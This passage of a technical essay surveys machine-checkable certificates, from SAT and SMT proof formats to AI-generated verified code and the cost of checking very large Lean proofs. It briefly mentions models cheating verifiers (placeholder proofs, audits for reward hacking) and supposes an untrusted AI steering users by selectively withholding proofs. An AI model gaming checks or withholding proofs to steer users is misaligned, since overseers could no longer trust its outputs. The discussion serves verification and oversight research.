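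Both formats also allow steps that don't follow from the earlier clauses, as long as they can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. For example, a solver can use such steps to introduce a new variable as shorthand for "*x* and *y*". The rule for these steps is called resolution asymmetric tautology, the "RAT" in both formats' names. It requires the new clause *C* to contain an alternative *l* such that, for every existing clause *D* that contains "not *l*", joining *C* to the rest of *D* gives a clause that passes the RUP test. Proofs can also delete clauses to save memory, which is always safe because removing a condition can't create a contradiction.

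In *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication*, Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2021) estimate that checking a DRAT proof usually takes about twice as long as solving the problem, while checking an LRAT proof takes negligible time in comparison. The solver has the hints for an LRAT proof available when it learns a clause, but recording them can be intricate, and the effort is wasted if the formula turns out to be satisfiable. Baek and colleagues therefore designed FRAT, a compromise in which the solver supplies whatever hints are convenient and another program fills in the rest.

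In *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) modified CaDiCaL, a leading solver, to write every hint itself. They compared the three routes on 127 unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT Competition, using the same verified checker as the last step of each.

| Format the solver writes | Extra time for producing and checking the proof, relative to solving alone |
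|---|---|
| DRAT | 180% |
| FRAT | 125% |
| LRAT | 30% |

Writing the hints slowed the solver by only about 5%, but it made the proofs larger. In one case, a 400-megabyte FRAT proof became a 3.8-gigabyte LRAT proof. Pollitt and colleagues shrank the proofs by starting at the empty clause, following the hints backwards, and discarding every clause they didn't reach. This often cut proofs to a half or a third of their size, and for one family of sudoku problems 99% of the proof was unnecessary.

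Oracle strings in proof-carrying code do the opposite, shortening the proof but requiring a more complex checker. When the aim is to keep the trusted base small, a longer certificate is usually better, at least until proofs reach the record sizes seen for some mathematical results.

Certificates are routine in the SAT community, whose annual competition has required solvers in its main track to produce proofs for about a decade. Pandey used the same tools to certify 121 results about the smallest circuits for various small tasks. For each result, a circuit shows that *m* gates suffice, and a refutation of the formula "there is a circuit with *m* − 1 gates" shows that *m* − 1 do not. Simple counting settled 10 of the lower bounds, and the other 111 needed a DRAT proof. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The largest proof was 301 megabytes and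 took over seven minutes to check.

None of the 121 values turned out to be wrong, but for 37 of them Pandey tested only whether the reported value was minimal and did not repeat the whole search. The default solver's proofs failed the check, at least through the usual Python interface, so Pandey had to switch to another solver. Small obstacles like this can lead people to settle for an unchecked answer.

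### Arithmetic and optimal answers

Many problems concern quantities. Suppose *x* and *y* are amounts of two products, and limited supplies impose two conditions:

- 2*x* + *y* ≤ 8
- *x* + 2*y* ≤ 7

A customer wants at least 6 units in total, so *x* + *y* ≥ 6. To show that this is impossible, a solver can supply three numbers, 1, 1 and 3, one for each condition. Multiplying the two supply conditions by 1 and adding them gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 15. Multiplying the customer's condition by 3 gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≥ 18, which contradicts the first result.

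These numbers are called Farkas multipliers, named after Gyula Farkas, who showed that every unsolvable system of linear inequalities has them. The checker first confirms that none of them is negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse an inequality. It then multiplies each inequality by its number and adds the results.

The same calculation certifies an optimum. Dividing 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 15 by 3 shows that the total *x* + *y* cannot exceed 5, and *x* = 3, *y* = 2 reaches 5. Solvers for such linear programs normally use rounded arithmetic, which is fast but inexact. McConnell and colleagues describe how to keep the speed without relying on the rounded results. The solver identifies which conditions determine the optimum, and the checker uses them to recompute the solution and the multipliers in exact fractions.

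Farkas multipliers are enough when the variables can take any value, but many decisions are all or nothing. Suppose three computers are linked in pairs, and a defender must monitor at least one end of every link. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 for a monitored computer and 0 for any other. The conditions are *a* + *b* ≥ 1, *b* + *c* ≥ 1 and *a* + *c* ≥ 1. If fractions were allowed, monitoring half of each computer would satisfy them at a total cost of 1.5. In reality the cost is at least 2, and a cutting-planes proof shows this in two steps:

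1. Add the three conditions to get 2*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* ≥ 3.
2. Divide by 2 to get *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 1.5, and round up to 2, because the left side is a whole number.

Together with a choice of two computers that covers every link, this certifies that 2 is optimal. VeriPB checks proofs that use this kind of reasoning. It can also certify that the optimal value lies between two bounds, which is useful when a solver runs out of time before proving the exact value. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) explains that VeriPB also handles ordinary clauses, by treating "*x* or not *y*" as *x* + (1 − *y*) ≥ 1.

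RUP alone can't confirm the second step above. If the checker assumes that *a* + *b* + *c* is at most 1, no single condition forces any variable to take a particular value, and the checker can't continue. The proof therefore has to include the additions and divisions. Some arguments that are short in cutting planes are also very awkward to write as clauses. Baek and colleagues report that the ability to reason about odd and even sums was often turned off in solvers for competitions, because the DRAT proofs were too difficult or too slow to produce. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) removed that obstacle by using VeriPB proofs instead. A requirement to supply proofs can thus discourage useful methods until someone finds a proof system that suits them.

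Koops and colleagues write that in earlier work, checking that an answer was optimal could take about 1,000 times as long as solving the problem. They reduced this to at most about 20 times for two leading solvers, including a final check by CakePB, a formally verified program. SAT competitions have traditionally allowed a factor of 9. Pandey notes that the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, for problems with yes-or-no variables and linear conditions, has a track that requires certificates of optimality. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) extends the method to plans, with certificates showing that no better plan achieves the same goal.

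### Solvers for programs

Software involves numbers, lists and other data, and reducing all of these to true-or-false variables is often impractical. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine a SAT solver with separate procedures for arithmetic, data types and so on. The SAT part treats "*n* > 0" and "*n* < 0" as two unrelated variables. If it makes both true, the arithmetic part supplies a new clause, "not *n* > 0 or not *n* < 0", and the search continues.

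A certificate has to justify every clause supplied in this way. Farkas multipliers justify the clauses for linear arithmetic. For equality, the certificate lists the substitutions, such as concluding that *b* has some property because *a* has it and *a* = *b*. The certificate must also account for the rewriting and simplification that SMT solvers do before they start searching. RAT steps are no longer safe, because a variable that stands for "*n* > 0" can't take whichever value is convenient. This variety makes SMT certificates much harder to produce and check than SAT ones, and existing checkers are either unverified or cover only some of the steps.

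### Checkers written by AI agents

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, by Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet, tries to fill this gap with AI labour. Its main target is Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust. Verus turns each program and its specification into a series of SMT queries and accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. A bug in z3 could therefore lead Verus to accept a faulty program.

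AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, extended z3 so that it writes a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. Where z3 can't justify a step, it marks a gap, and the checker rejects any certificate that depends on one. For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers. They proved the first correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, and wrote the second in Rust for speed and verified it with Verus. Verus relies on z3, the same solver whose answers the Rust checkers check. To avoid this circularity, Philipp also certifies z3's answers about the Rust checkers, using the Isabelle checkers, which don't depend on Verus.

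The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. The times below also include checking that Verus correctly translated its intermediate code into each query.

| Source of the queries | Queries | Original verification (seconds) | Certification (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker for answer-set programs | 1,944 | 75.0 | 544.9 |
| Checker for SMT | 1,394 | 1,290.9 | 743.2 |
| Checker for LRAT | 195 | 17.7 | 31.6 |
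| 17 example packages | 193 | 21.1 | 25.6 |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,404.7 | 1,345.3 |

Overall, certification took about as long as the original verification, but the SMT checker, which was unusually slow to verify, accounts for most of the total time. For the answer-set checker, certification took about seven times as long as verification.

Researchers have used answer-set programming, a rule-based language for search problems, to look for attacks on security protocols. The agents modified clingo, an answer-set solver, to write proofs, which made solving take about 16% longer. Both answer-set checkers accepted 15,662 of the 15,693 proofs it produced. On large SAT proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, the verified LRAT checker was as fast as the fastest unverified checker.

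These results come from a favourable setting. About 95% of the SMT queries come from the project's own checkers. Of the 17 example packages, nine came from a tutorial that Philipp had written earlier, and an agent wrote the other eight to explore Verus's features before the certificate format existed. Philipp says that full coverage of this code doesn't predict coverage of other people's code. The SMT checkers reject queries about strings, for example. All the measurements come from one laptop that was also doing other work. Still, the results show that AI agents can now build verified checkers for large existing solvers, a task that used to take specialists years.

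The project also found that five solvers other people rely on gave wrong answers. One was z3, which reported that a simple problem about finite sets was unsatisfiable, although it has an obvious solution. Another was clasp, the search engine inside clingo, which reported a wrong optimum.

Three proof checkers accepted proofs of false claims. One accepted an empty clause with no hints, and so wrongly verified that the satisfiable clauses "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or *y*" contradict each other. Another, drat-trim, read the number −010 as −8, because some programming languages treat numbers with a leading zero as base eight. The new verified checkers rejected all these bad proofs, and in later tests also rejected every forged SAT proof that Philipp had prepared as an attack.

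The fifth solver, Sundance, made an error that no proof checker could detect from the proof alone. Its input can contain temporary conditions that a later command cancels, but Sundance ignored the cancellation. When a script asserted *x* = 1, cancelled it and then asserted *x* = 2, Sundance combined the two conditions and returned "unsatisfiable". The verified LRAT checker accepted the proof, which was valid because *x* can't be both 1 and 2, but *x* = 1 no longer applied. A checker therefore has to read the original problem and confirm that the proof uses only conditions still in force, as Philipp's SMT checkers do.

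The same problem arises one stage earlier, where Verus translates Rust code into its intermediate code. Philipp knows of three bugs in that stage that make Verus accept false claims about programs. In these cases, Verus sends z3 a query that is unsatisfiable, z3 answers correctly, and the certificate passes every check.

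## Proofs attached to the outputs of AI systems

A compiler can attach proofs only of properties its designers planned for, and a solver can certify answers only to the kinds of problem it handles. A language model can attempt code and a proof for almost any specification, but it often fails. Systems that ask language models for proofs therefore need a way to retry and a rule for what to do when retries run out.

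### Code completions with a safety proof

*Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) proposed proof-carrying code completions for programmers who use AI coding assistants. The assistant usually runs on a company's servers, so a programmer who accepts its code trusts both the model and the company. A proof that the programmer can check locally removes the need to trust either.

The programmer describes the task in English and chooses safety properties from a ready-made list. One property forbids file paths that contain "..", which attackers use to reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to stay in. The system converts the chosen properties into preconditions on the functions that can do damage, such as those that open and write files. The generated code can affect the rest of the computer only through these functions. A language model then writes the code in Dafny, a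 programming language whose built-in verifier checks that every call to a dangerous function meets its preconditions. If the check fails, the system sends the error messages back to the model, stopping after five attempts.

The programmer writes no formal logic and can reuse the same properties for every task. In the prototype, though, the researchers converted the properties into preconditions by hand, and a mistake in that step would produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

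Kamran and colleagues tried GPT-4 on one task, writing a function that adds a file name to the path of a documents folder. GPT-4's ordinary Python version joined the two, so a file name such as "../../etc/passwd" would lead outside the folder. GPT-4's Dafny version passed on the first attempt, used about 3,350 tokens (word fragments) and cost about 11 cents.

The Dafny function has a precondition that the file name contains no dangerous pattern, so any code that calls it has to prove this. The function itself doesn't clean up or reject dangerous names. If the caller is an unverified program that takes names from a web form, a bad name still gets through unless somebody adds a check.

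### Vericoding

In vericoding, a human specifies what the code should do and what it must avoid, and a model writes both the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Many came from older benchmarks, and language models translated them from one language to another.

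In one task, the function takes two binary numbers, each represented as a list of 0s and 1s, and must return their sum in the same form. The specification doesn't mention carrying digits. The model has to find a method and prove that it works for lists of every length.

The model receives a file with gaps for the code and the proof, and can't edit the specification. A script first searches the model's answer for known tricks, such as Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. Then the proof checker runs. If either step fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. It has five attempts, or ten on an especially hard set of problems about very large numbers.

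| Language | Best single model | Tasks it solved | Tasks that at least one of nine models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The scores differ partly because the model has to supply different things in each language. In Dafny and Verus, it adds invariants and intermediate claims to the code, and an SMT solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof. In Lean, the model has to guide the proof itself. A Dafny certificate is therefore easier to write, but its trusted base includes an SMT solver, which is much larger than Lean's kernel. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the low Lean score mostly to models having trained on mathematical proofs rather than proofs about code. They attribute the low Verus score partly to machine-level details such as overflow, which Dafny's idealised numbers avoid.

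The models wrote code easily but struggled with the proofs, and they failed more often on longer solutions. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. The researchers inspected a sample of the successes by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated, so some of the proofs did not show that the code solved the original problem.

Models have improved quickly since then. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (October 2026) describes training a model with a program verifier's verdicts and error messages as the reward, with an audit for cheating that could overrule the verifier. The paper reports that success on unseen code-generation tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a set of Dafny programs, and from 56.3% to 100% on another set, SWE-Proof. The model also improved on three sets of problems it had not trained on, one in a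 proof language new to it.

Real software consists of many files that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 such projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. One specification in a banking example is that a new account starts with a balance of zero. The agent had 90 minutes to write all the functions in a project and prove all the specifications. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. The hardest specifications depended on facts about the whole project, which the agent first had to discover and prove as a shared library of lemmas.

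Ye and colleagues also let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that several specifications contradicted one another. While building the benchmark, they used such proofs to find errors that human reviewers had missed. Without this option, users cannot tell whether an agent's failure to find a proof is due to the agent or the specification.

AI systems can also add proofs to code that people wrote long ago. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. As in the original proof-carrying code, the proofs concern the compiled code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google testing project, and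 the proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

### Decisions under published rules

Avni and colleagues' proof-carrying output is meant for decisions that must follow regulations, such as how much tax someone owes. A named authority publishes the rule as a predicate, φ(*x*, *y*), which equals 1 if output *y* complies with the rule for input *x*. The inputs are signed documents and multiple-choice answers. The AI system returns *y* with a proof that φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) handles ordinary logic, and temporal logics handle rules about change over time.

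Before acting on an output, the user, whether a person or a company, has independent validators check the proof. The user then records a cryptographic commitment to the query, specification, output, proof, validator version and time on an append-only ledger, where nobody can alter past entries. The commitment fixes these contents without revealing them, and the user discloses the proof only in an audit. If a self-driving car crashes, its operator can't deny what the system output or replace the justification with a better one afterwards.

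Avni and colleagues built working versions for three cases: computing tax, checking that an autonomous vehicle obeys its rules, and checking that recommendations meet transparency requirements. They also suggest that regulators publish small language models, trained on example cases with proofs, to help people produce the proofs.

The method covers only decidable predicates, meaning those that a program can always determine to be true or false. A rule can refer to every item on a list, but not to every whole number, and rules about time must concern a limited period. The method does not cover free-form prose, the truth of the inputs, or the correctness of the specification. If a taxpayer signs a false statement of income, the system can still prove that it calculated the correct tax on the stated amount.

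A validator that has *x* and *y* could often evaluate φ(*x*, *y*) without a proof. For a tax return, this might mean redoing the arithmetic. A proof saves work if evaluating the rule directly would take much longer than checking the proof, for example because the rule covers a huge number of combinations. In simpler cases, most of the benefit comes from the ledger, which Avni and colleagues call their primary security contribution.

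An AI agent may query a database, send a payment and delete a file before it gives a final answer. A proof about the answer would come too late to prevent a harmful payment, so each action needs a check before it happens. One way is to extend Kamran and colleagues' approach by treating each of the agent's tools as a function with preconditions. A payment tool might require that the recipient is on an approved list. The tool would reject any call that doesn't meet its preconditions, and a rejected call would change nothing. If a rule depends on what the agent did earlier, such as a daily spending limit, the system also needs a record of those actions that the agent can't edit. Cryptographic certificates can help protect that record.

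An ordinary program can look up a recipient or add up a day's spending without a proof. Proofs are more useful when an agent wants to do something with many possible consequences, such as run a script it has just written. A policy might require that the script never send customer records over the network, whatever input it receives. A proof can establish this, whereas running the script a few times tests only some of the possible inputs.

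### Models trained to prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train a model to convince a fixed checker that its answers are correct. These self-proving models give an answer and then prove it, sometimes over several rounds of questions from the checker. Soundness means that, for every input and every possible prover, the checker accepts a wrong answer with at most a small, known probability. The model's ability to prove its answers holds only on average over the inputs it is likely to receive.

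The researchers tested this on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and the certificate consists of the numbers 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The checker confirms this equation and that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The checker needs both tests to reject wrong answers. The wrong answer 9 divides both numbers, but no certificate can satisfy the equation for it. The wrong answer 36 satisfies the equation with 8 and −10, but it doesn't divide 198.

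Amit and colleagues trained small models (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, each training example contained the two numbers, the answer and a valid certificate. They continued one model's training with reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, in which the model wrote its own certificates and learned only from those the checker accepted. This method requires a model that already succeeds some of the time. They trained another model on examples that also included intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way of finding the certificate.

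| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained with intermediate steps could also prove answers for some pairs that needed more steps than its training examples contained. Learning from verifier feedback took four million rounds of training, compared with 100,000 for learning from transcripts.

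This was a demonstration, since any computer can find greatest common divisors and their certificates almost instantly. Each model also handled only one type of question. But Amit and colleagues note that training large, general models on a checker's verdicts has since become common among AI developers.

### How much proof AI can supply

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, fills 129 pages, and mathematicians expected it would take years to translate into a form a computer could check. Anthropic reports that in 2026 a team of Claude agents did it in 11 days, working from a simplified version of the proof. The result is about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library. In a longer account, Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems and about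 533,000 supporting lemmas.

The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which. A researcher occasionally told them what to prove next. Lean checked the finished proof, and another program confirmed that it proves the theorem as stated in Mathlib.

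In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, examines what the code establishes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He says in one passage that around 45% of the papers have Lean code and in another that 290 do, which is about 40%. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

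The proof in a 166-page OpenAI paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, took 17 hours to check in Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* compares this with a 2005 estimate that a person needs about 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. At that rate, 166 pages would take one person more than three years, and research papers are much denser than textbooks.

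### The cost of producing proofs

Formal proofs about software used to require a great deal of skilled labour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives two examples. The proof for CompCert, a C compiler, took about three person-years, and the one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about twenty. People wrote the seL4 proof at an average of about 10,000 lines per person-year. Claude agents wrote more than a million lines a day, although much of their proof is less compact than a person's would be.

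Machines now do the work that people used to do, but it still costs money. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the median project by GPT-5.5 contained 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, or about 17 lines of proof for every line of code. The agent typically finished the code within the first 30 minutes and spent the remaining hour on proofs. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, roughly 460 for each line of the finished proof, so most of them must have gone into reasoning and failed attempts. Individuals can already afford smaller projects. Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalise a theorem about writing large odd numbers as sums of three primes, using three personal subscriptions.

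A proof requirement can also make code slower. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, slower one. With the simpler algorithms, the agents proved all 250 specifications involved, compared with 201 when they had to use the originals. The slower code was still correct. Its users could add a limit on running time to the specification, but then the agent would also have to prove that the code met that limit.

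People also have to check that the specification matches what they mean. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that when Claude wrote proofs about cryptography, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which needed careful review over dozens of iterations. A mathematical theorem may take only a few lines to state, but a full cryptographic protocol can require reviewing a thousand lines of Lean. The company still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. To speed up the review, it had Claude put the Lean statements and English versions side by side in a document.

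Choosing from a list of safety properties, as in Kamran and colleagues' system, takes far less effort because experts can write each property once for everyone. But such properties don't show that the code does what it is meant to do, since a function that always returns an error message could satisfy all of them.

### The cost of refusing outputs without proofs

The greatest-common-divisor experiment shows how many correct answers users can lose by insisting on proofs. Out of 1,000 pairs, the model trained on plain transcripts gets about 988 right and proves about 603. Users who accept only proved answers therefore avoid about 12 wrong answers but lose about 385 right ones. With the model trained on intermediate steps, they avoid about 14 wrong answers and lose only about 26 right ones. Improving the model's ability to prove its answers helped these users far more than a slight gain in accuracy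 would have.

The loss would be larger for OpenAI's papers. Readers who accepted only papers whose Lean code states the main theorem would keep about 252 of the 722 and set aside about 470. So far, a sign error has led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. The other papers set aside may contain undiscovered errors, but many are probably correct, and some may be important. Mathematicians can set a paper aside and check it later, but an operating system can't put off deciding whether to run a program, and running a faulty one could do serious damage.

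Strict requirements affect large projects most, because one missing proof makes the whole project fail. GPT-5.5 proved at least three-quarters of the specifications in half of the 16 projects it failed to complete. The remaining code might have been faulty, or correct but hard to prove, and the failed attempts don't show which.

Users can reduce these losses by asking for proofs only where they need them, as BCF does in the Linux kernel. In Kamran and colleagues' design, Dafny checks each dangerous call separately, so a programmer can keep the parts that pass and rewrite the rest. People can also test unproved code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do much harm, but they depend on the sandbox to contain it.

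An untrusted AI system could also steer its users by withholding proofs, as a theorem-proving oracle could by staying silent. Users might notice that proofs were missing for one kind of answer if the system normally proved 96% of its answers, but they would be much less likely to notice if it normally proved 60%.

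## What it costs to check very large proofs

Users who require proofs also have to check them, and some AI-written proofs are now enormous. Lean took 17 hours to check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example. The case for requiring proofs assumes that checking takes little computation, but that assumption combines two claims, one much safer than the other.

### Time per step and number of steps

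The time needed to check a certificate usually grows roughly in proportion to its number of steps, as Tegmark and Omohundro say of formal proofs. It is less safe to assume that the certificate is small compared with the problem. This is true of a pair of factors, but not of the certificates for many negative answers, such as that a problem has no solution.

Suppose a prover has to show that no setting of 20 on-off switches will start a machine, and its only method is to list every setting with the reason it fails. The list has about a million lines, so a checker that checks a million lines a second finishes in about one second. With 40 switches, the list has about a trillion lines and checking takes nearly 13 days. With 60, it takes more than 36,000 years, although each line is as quick to check as before. If the machine has a broken power cable, a proof that uses this fact needs only a few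 lines in all three cases.

### What slows a checker down

Even the claim about time per step fails when a single step can require a lot of computation. Lean allows proof by computation. A proof that 8053 is prime can name a program that tries every possible divisor, and the kernel then runs it. This takes one line, but the kernel has to do all the divisions. A line that makes the kernel count to 10²⁰ one number at a time would be about as short, and at a billion numbers a second it would take about 3,000 years to check.

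The Riemann proof contains heavy steps of this kind. Sutherland ran a checker called lean4lean on each of the proof's 175,187 modules, or source files. Five exceeded the checker's default step limit because they contained computations that the kernel had to do. They passed when he raised the limit.

Such limits stop a hostile prover from making a checker run forever, but they also make the checker reject some valid proofs. Keel's certificates and LRAT proofs avoid this problem because none of their steps can trigger a long computation.

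Memory is another constraint. Any step can cite any earlier one, so the checker has to keep earlier results available, and it slows down badly if they no longer fit in memory. Reading the certificate also takes time. At 500 megabytes a second, a common speed for a solid-state drive, the 61.6-gigabyte Riemann export takes about two minutes to read, and two petabytes (two million gigabytes) would take 46 days.

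Using many processors helps if the checker can divide the work. A proof in Lean relies on what earlier theorems state, not on their proofs, so different processors can check different theorems at the same time. But Lean's own kernels use only one thread, so they run no faster on a machine with 80 threads.

The method used to make a checker trustworthy can also slow down each step. Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify everything it did in a simpler logical system based on set theory. Each run would have produced its own justification, so nobody would have had to prove the checker itself correct. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it had to construct and pass around many extra statements, and it often had to recheck types before simplifying an expression. He calls this work the "certification tax", and he eventually gave up on the design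 because it was too slow.

Claude, under Breitner's supervision, later wrote con-leche, a checker with a single proof of correctness that covers every run. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura, who created Lean, reports that con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel when checking Mathlib. He concludes that the extra assurance has no performance penalty.

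### SAT proofs of terabytes and petabytes

Two results from SAT solvers are clear counterexamples to the claim that certificates are small. The first concerns triples of whole numbers that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. Mathematicians had asked whether one could colour every whole number red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825.

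The formula for the impossible case has fewer than 20,000 clauses and takes up a few hundred kilobytes. The proof that it has no solution takes up almost 200 terabytes, several hundred million times as much.

Heule and his colleagues split the problem into about a million pieces and solved them on 800 cores in about two days, using roughly 35,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). Checking took roughly 16,000 core-hours. Each piece had its own proof, so a computer could check one and delete it before going on to the next. They also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct the whole proof. The file takes less storage than the proof, but reconstructing the proof requires solving the pieces again.

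In 2017, Heule settled a similar question about the equation *a* + *b* = *c*. He showed that the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can be coloured with five colours, so that no solution is all one colour, only if *n* is at most 160. The proof of this result, known as Schur number five, takes up about two petabytes. Solving the problem took about 14 core-years, and checking the proof took about 36, including adding hints for a formally verified checker.

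The Schur proof was ten times as large as the earlier one and took about twenty times as long to check, so checking time stayed within roughly a factor of two of proportional growth. But checking took more than twice as much computation as solving. Users of such a check still don't have to trust the solver, but they need more computing power than the prover. The proposal to check a powerful AI system's outputs with a small, simple program assumes that checking takes less computing power than producing the proof.

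### Checking the Riemann proof

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been measured in unusual detail because so many people checked it at once. It proves five theorems, including the corresponding statement for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the source code, counts 17,374,215 lines, about seven times as many as Mathlib, with an average of 99 lines per module.

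Compiling the proof was a much bigger job than checking it. Much of a Lean source file consists of short instructions, such as "simplify this" or "try the usual rules of arithmetic". Compiling the file carries out these instructions to produce the detailed proof. Someone can then export that proof to a separate checker, which only has to confirm it.

Compiling the source took 21 hours on a powerful rented Amazon machine, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. More machines would shorten this considerably, because a module has to wait only for the modules it imports. The longest chain of imports has 203 modules, so thousands of others can compile in the meantime.

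Checking the export was far quicker. The table gives the times in thread-hours, the number of threads times the hours they ran. These are upper limits, since some threads may have been idle part of the time.

| Checker | What it checked | Time | Threads | Thread-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Riemann proof | 27 min 42 s | 80 | 36.9 |
| con-leche | Riemann proof | 3 min 15 s | 64 | 3.5 |
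| con-leche | Mathlib | about 100 s | 8 | 0.2 |

Rented computers commonly cost a few cents per thread-hour, so either check of the Riemann proof costs no more than a few dollars. If the compilation had used 64 threads for its 21 hours, it would have taken 1,344 thread-hours, nearly 400 times as many as con-leche needed.

The two checkers read the same file, but nanoda used more than ten times as much processor time. The choice of checker can therefore matter as much as a tenfold difference in proof length. The Riemann proof has about seven times as many lines as Mathlib, and con-leche took about 16 times as long to check it. The runs used different machines, and 64 threads seldom do eight times the work of eight threads, so the figures are consistent with checking time growing roughly in proportion to length but can't confirm it precisely.

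Memory was a bigger obstacle than time. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory for this proof, and Sutherland recommends about 100 for the full procedure with several checkers, more than most personal computers have. The export compresses to 7.7 gigabytes, an eighth of its full size, which suggests much of the text is repetitive.

Sutherland's compilation finished at 16:43 UTC on November 20, the day Alpöge released the proof. Nanoda accepted the export at 19:05, and a newer version of con-leche accepted it at 21:19. Sutherland had to use the newer version because the versions of con-leche and its sister checker con-ron that came with Lean returned no verdict, as the proof uses a kind of data type they didn't support. When he updated his page at 22:05, Lean's single-threaded kernels were still checking the export.

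*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the official kernel had also accepted the proof by the next afternoon. Dozens of people had compiled the source and obtained the same export file. The statement adds that checking the export is safer than compiling the source, because the export is inert data, while compiling could run malicious code hidden in the source. A user who doesn't trust the prover can therefore leave compiling, which is riskier and takes a lot of computation, to others and check only the exported file. The user still has to confirm that the file proves the right theorem. Two tools did this by comparing the proved theorem with Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis.

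### The same theorems in 76,000 lines

Volunteers soon tried to shorten the proof. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, while the rest develops the mathematics the argument needs, much of it new to Mathlib. Jay reports that deleting everything the final theorems don't use would have saved at most about 8%, and the volunteers never got their reduced version to compile.

On November 25, five days after the original release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while researchers gave direction and advice. A compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code. Counting comments and blank lines, it has 113,000, about 1/150 as many as the original. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code.

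Sernau described the method only roughly. He expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed the result back into definitions. This exposed repetition that the boundaries between modules had hidden. Some parts needed new arguments, including one that removed everything to do with Vandiver's conjecture, a problem about prime numbers.

An independent developer was already doing something similar on a $100 ChatGPT plan, using a single agent running GPT-6.2 Sol. He had reached 35,000 lines and thought he was about 70% done. If he was right, his finished version would have been about 50,000 lines, so the large saving probably didn't depend on a special resource at Anthropic.

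The compact edition compiles in one to two hours on 12 cores with 24 gigabytes of memory if Mathlib is already compiled. That is at most 24 core-hours, and an ordinary desktop computer can do it.

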